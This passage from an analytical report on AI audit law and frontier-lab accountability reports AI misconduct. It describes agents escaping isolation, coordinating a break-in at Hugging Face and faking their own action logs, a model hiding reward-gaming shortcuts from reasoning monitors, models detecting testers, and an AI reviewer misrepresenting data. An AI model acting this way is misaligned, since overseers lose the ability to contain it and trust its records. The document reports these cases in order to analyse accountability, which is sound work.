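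Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that model makers can use to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for outside evaluators in many cases, though a company can do without them if, for example, it cannot find qualified ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

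Companies must meet these duties whether or not they sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from them, test a model itself, restrict its sale and impose fines. It therefore has much more power to hold companies to account for their documentation than the Foundation Model Transparency Index does.

Audits play a larger part in another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Its audit requirement covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites the Act and Local Law 144 as examples of laws requiring independent audits every year. Under the Act, the platform chooses and pays the auditor, as the Commission had proposed, but the auditor must not have sold it related services in the previous year and cannot stay for more than ten years in a row.

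The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform met its duties, which include assessing the risks of its recommendation software. If the opinion is not fully favourable, the platform has one month to explain what it will do about each recommendation, or why it won't act on it. The platform then publishes the audit report and its own response, with confidential details removed, and sends the full versions to regulators. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on audit findings, which is one of its largest gaps, so an employer can publish a poor result and do nothing.

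The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and auditors concluded that some platforms had failed particular duties. A regulator that can investigate by itself doesn't have to wait for these auditors, whom the companies pay. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The audits did not start that case, because the Commission had announced its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out.

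### Disclosure and verification in US state laws

US state laws on frontier models differ mainly in whether they require anyone to check what companies disclose. Suppose a developer's policy promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before release. Under a disclosure duty, the developer publishes the policy and a report on the results. Under a verification duty, an outsider examines the test records to find out whether the tests took place, used the right version of the model, and produced the published results. Even then, the tests may be too easy. To address that, a law would have to set a standard for the tests or forbid releasing a model that fails them.

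SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have required developers to undergo yearly audits by independent assessors and to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have forbidden them to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster but vetoed the bill. An article in Lawfare reported that he thought it would restrict frontier AI too broadly and fit poorly with the pace of change.

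Newsom then convened a group of experts, who proposed a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The state passed a narrower law, SB 53, later that year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the yearly audits, extended the usual deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and limited penalties to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, penalties could have reached 30% of the cost of the computing used to train a model.

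New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The law takes effect in January 2027. Its disclosure duties are similar, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and read what they submit.

Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California passed two related laws that year. One requires a state agency to gather experts to set standards for organisations that verify AI, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones. Virginia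 directed a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for these measures and advised lawmakers on several of them, so its description of them as a foundation reflects its hopes more than any results so far.

California's register could help companies and regulators find qualified auditors, but registration won't make auditors truthful, just as certification didn't in Gujarat. A ban on unregistered auditors must define "audit" carefully, or it could discourage tests that companies didn't request, such as Gender Shades.

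The main laws can be compared by what companies record, who checks it and what may follow:

| Law | What the company records | Who checks it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios for a hiring tool | An auditor the employer or vendor hires | Fines for a missing audit, but none for a bad ratio |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Design, data, tests and limits | Usually the vendor, then authorities on request | Fines, or withdrawal of the tool |
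| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training, tests and, for some models, risk measures | The Commission, and sometimes outside evaluators | Fines, or limits on the model's sale |
| Digital Services Act | How the platform meets its duties | An auditor the platform pays, and regulators | The platform must act or explain, and may face fines |
| SB 53 | Risk policy, release reports and incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
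| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### How much to leave to the companies

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues for California's flexible approach. Lawmakers face what the report calls an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. Because companies have much of the expertise, SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices, and it requires them to publish evidence that lawmakers can use later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also presented the law as a way to generate evidence.

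New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of fixing an audit method too early. The city prescribed a formula that auditors could follow while learning little about how employers used the tools. For example, an auditor of a scoring tool compares how many men and women scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. A similar formula for frontier models might be out of date before the first audits were finished.

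Detailed rules also take time and money. Illinois's human rights department drafted detailed rules on how employers should tell people about AI in employment decisions but had postponed them by June 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A small employer that leases a hiring tool has much less money for audits and lawyers than the developers that SB 53 covers. That law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Cost is therefore a better argument for leniency towards employers than towards frontier developers.

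Supporters of strict duties reply that a company's evidence has limited use if nobody can check it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state could enforce SB 53 only in fairly extreme cases. The group is an advocacy organisation, but it could quote the California experts, who had called transparency alone "insufficient" and pointed to the tobacco industry's record of misleading the public. Singer and colleagues also want California to go beyond SB 53 and strengthen outside assessment. Some contributors to their report know the subject well but now have a stake in how it develops, having since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports under the law.

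Trade secrets are a reason to limit what the public sees, but not to keep auditors and regulators out. The Digital Services Act already provides for a full report for regulators and an edited one for the public. Immature standards are a harder problem. If lawmakers required a yearly audit but nobody agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, developers could choose an auditor with an easy test, just as employers in New York could rely on test data that revealed nothing.

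Wright and colleagues suggested setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. Bad results would then have consequences, but some employers would be punished for chance results, especially those with few applicants. Checking 23 ratios per audit would make false alarms even more likely. A minimum would also increase the temptation to choose favourable data. Requiring employers to investigate and explain a low ratio, as platforms must do under the Digital Services Act, would be less arbitrary.

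Much of what went wrong in New York would have happened even with mature tests. The city could cover every tool that scores applicants, regardless of how much weight employers give the score, as Wright and colleagues recommended. It could also require employers to send each audit to a public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues proposed, and keep old audits there. Employers that used a scoring tool without filing an audit would then be breaking the law, and officials could look for them without waiting for complaints. None of these changes requires agreement on the best measure of bias, so lawmakers can be strict about who must report and where while leaving auditors some freedom over how to test.

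The same distinction could help with frontier models. Before deciding which tests developers must pass, a state could require them to keep exact copies of released models and complete test records, and to give auditors access to both. Illinois now requires yearly audits and California does not, but comparing the two states will not show clearly whether audits work. Most large developers operate in both, and a developer that changes a model because of an audit in Illinois will probably sell the changed model in California too.

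## Case reports from frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies published long safety reports before any law required them, and some of these reports, such as Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, contain findings that a company might have preferred to keep private. Recent cases show in detail how companies decide what to disclose, which outsiders can check it, and what those outsiders can publish. The cases can't show how common these practices are, and people with a stake in the outcome wrote much of the record.

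### An unwelcome finding in a safety report

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it makes as it works on a task. The model then discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought the training had worked.

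Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The disclosure is useful to other companies, which could easily make the same mistake. It was also fairly comfortable for Google, because it supports a policy the company already follows. Readers can't tell whether Google made other mistakes that would have been more embarrassing to admit.

The results for Gemini 4 Argon itself were better. It did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The strength of the evidence against sabotage depends on how many tests were run and how varied they were.

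Models may also behave differently for the people who test them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while presenting themselves under different identities. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the researchers presented themselves as an AI company's employees. The effect was small on average, but it could make a company's own tests look slightly too favourable. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so testers may not notice when they have been recognised.

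Outsiders contribute some of the evidence in system cards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways they do this. An outside team may apply its own methods to an early version of a model, as METR did with GPT-5. Specialists may try scenarios from their field and score how much the model helps. Outsiders may also review the company's own tests instead of running new ones.

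OpenAI used this last approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. To estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its methods. It changed some of them in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

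The Digital Services Act requires a similar response from platforms after an unfavourable audit. But OpenAI responded voluntarily and did not have to satisfy any regulator with its reasons.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

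METR soon called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then agreed to an investigation of this incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation. Wijk and Cotra are on METR's staff, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

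They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
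- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the last. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. The agreed period ended on July 13, so the investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

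The questions were mostly about what the agents did and hardly about what OpenAI's staff had decided. On Bovens's definition, the company is the actor that owes an explanation. METR could establish that agents had found a way to communicate, but not whether anyone at OpenAI should have prevented it.

Within these limits, the investigators had unusually good access. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search meant to find every agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unredacted reasoning. OpenAI also supplied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

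The reviewers could not run new tests on the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they checked the data OpenAI gave them by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages, although many transcripts had small gaps.

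The extra visits corrected a mistake that the investigators would have missed if they had stopped after the planned two days. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often in the agents' messages, and the investigators first took it for a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

### What the investigators found

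OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to generate the codes they were supposed to capture, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up that check.

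The agents' motive affects what a company should do next. Restricting access to the answers can be enough if agents are only trying to get them, but if agents are trying to deceive the scorer, the company also has to protect the scorer and the records used for scoring.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% managed to fake some entries, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small tests, but acknowledged that they might have missed more skilful fakes. The system under investigation had altered some of the records itself, whereas auditors usually worry that the company might do so.

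The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made serious mistakes, leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and describing one agent's plainly deceptive act too charitably. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule it out.

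OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some passages. It also removed details about how the main model was trained. The published version opens with a statement that OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to the conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore judge how much the restrictions affected the report.

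The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators. These considerations affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission is unusually frank, but readers can't tell how much milder the report became.

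Even so, Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found METR's report far more revealing than OpenAI's own. He complained that OpenAI's report mostly failed to answer the questions people most wanted answered and showed little reflection on decision-making and safety culture. But METR had agreed not to examine the safeguards, so its report could not fill the gap there either.

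### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state has not yet proved this.

Unlike METR's investigation, a lawsuit usually lets the parties demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, and the company cannot limit them to seven questions it has agreed to in advance. If the state wins, the court can also impose consequences, which METR could not do. SB 53 already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to California, but the companies write those reports themselves.

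Courts are slow, however, and many cases end in a settlement before a judge decides what happened. Meta, for example, settled the case over its housing ads without admitting wrongdoing. Fear of liability may keep companies from publishing audits, and it could also make them less willing to invite investigators. If so, lawmakers may have to make such investigations compulsory, because companies would have the least reason to invite investigators after the worst incidents.

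### Who decides what evaluators publish

METR negotiated special terms for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's ordinary contracts, excerpts of which it published in 2025, gave the company more control. Evaluators could use their results in research publications only if OpenAI approved the text in writing. They also needed written permission to reveal confidential information, which included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. An evaluator under such a contract might not be allowed to say what it had agreed to leave out.

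OpenAI's reasons for these reviews were to protect confidential information and check facts. The first concern is legitimate, since an evaluator may see trade secrets or learn how to get dangerous information out of a model. OpenAI also said that it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. But evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money, so even those that decline payment need the company to let them evaluate its models again.

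METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. Accepting such terms let METR study the model's raw reasoning and a version without its usual guardrails. A security team's review for dangerous details would be easier to justify than a communications team's, because part of a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. Readers at least learn from the note who could have removed unfavourable material, though it doesn't show that OpenAI removed any.

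Companies may also want to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before they become public. This makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the delay needs a fixed limit, as is common when security researchers report software flaws. Otherwise a company could postpone an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

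### The dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

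The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed OpenAI's account and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

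Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. A company needs some rules about sensitive information, and an employee whose job is to inform evaluators may disagree with managers about where those rules apply. Whoever is right, the dismissals may affect the remaining staff. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, but evaluators will learn less if employees believe that a candid conversation could get them fired.

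### Four embedded assessors

A month before the dismissals, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had just proposed something similar. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access the public doesn't have.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. But a model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. The attack on Hugging Face mostly involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would not have caught it. Apollo Research's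 business is evaluating AI models, so it would gain from embedded evaluation, but the attack supports its argument.

Others doubt that people who work inside a company can stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless as none. But he warned that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it harder to criticise staff who had become almost friends. Rotating auditors between companies would reduce this risk, but they would know each company's systems less well.

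OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, 2026:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
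| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. Transluce's staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

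To limit conflicts of interest, Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval before they start, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's position is more complicated. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cited a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, which seems fair since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

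If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete findings. It comes closest in these agreements to being a forum in Bovens's sense, but it is part of OpenAI's own structure. None of the published terms lets an assessor take an unresolved dispute to an outside body.

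Transluce controls the text of its public report, except that OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is serious because an internal-only model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, stated that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects readers' ability to assess that conclusion.

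Apollo has stricter rules for conversations. It cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't raise a concern with the assessors in confidence.

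Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but plans a broader assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

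Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling different commitments, under an agreement called the White House Accord, and had not mentioned Altman's promise. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI was retreating from that promise, but hoped the pilots would be a step towards it.

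GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for escalating concerns. OpenAI's programme gives at least Transluce such a route, but the pilots with known lengths last six weeks and four months. A company that knew when its assessors were leaving could hold back a risky project until they had gone. GovAI also wants assessors to examine how a company monitors its internal agents and what security controls it places on them, the areas most relevant to the Hugging Face attack.

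The early signs are mixed. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Apollo could say so because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. This right makes it harder for OpenAI to present an inconclusive assessment as a clean result, though it doesn't give Apollo the missing access.

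### Whether companies respond to evaluations

Access and publication do little for accountability if bad findings have no consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

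They then classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly linked it to the evaluation.

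They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A company that quietly fixed a flaw to avoid admitting it would count as not having responded, so companies did not necessarily ignore the 86% of serious problems that have no recorded response. If they had quietly fixed half of these 154 problems, they would have dealt with 57% of the total. Based on the public record, companies could have dealt with anywhere from 14% to 100% of the serious problems. A missing hiring audit in New York proves little for much the same reason.

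The sample could also mislead in either direction. Evaluators sometimes report problems privately, and a problem that the company fixes before release may never appear as an adverse finding, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. The study would also miss some of the worst findings if companies used their contracts to block publication. Casper came to the study with a known position, having argued for greater auditor access in earlier work and contributed to GovAI's recommendations.

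The Belfer study's main strength is that it started from the evaluations, whether or not they had any effect, which avoids a bias towards successful audits. It also covers effects that a company might not mention. For example, NPR reported that a METR assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation. Those calls could count as influence on policy even if Anthropic changed nothing.

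Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance. Requiring companies to answer each serious finding within a fixed time would show which findings they had rejected and why. But only a new test can establish whether a repair worked, as with IBM's software after Gender Shades, and evaluators need access to both the old model and the new one to compare them. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so evaluators could not compare it with a repaired version unless the company chose to restore it.
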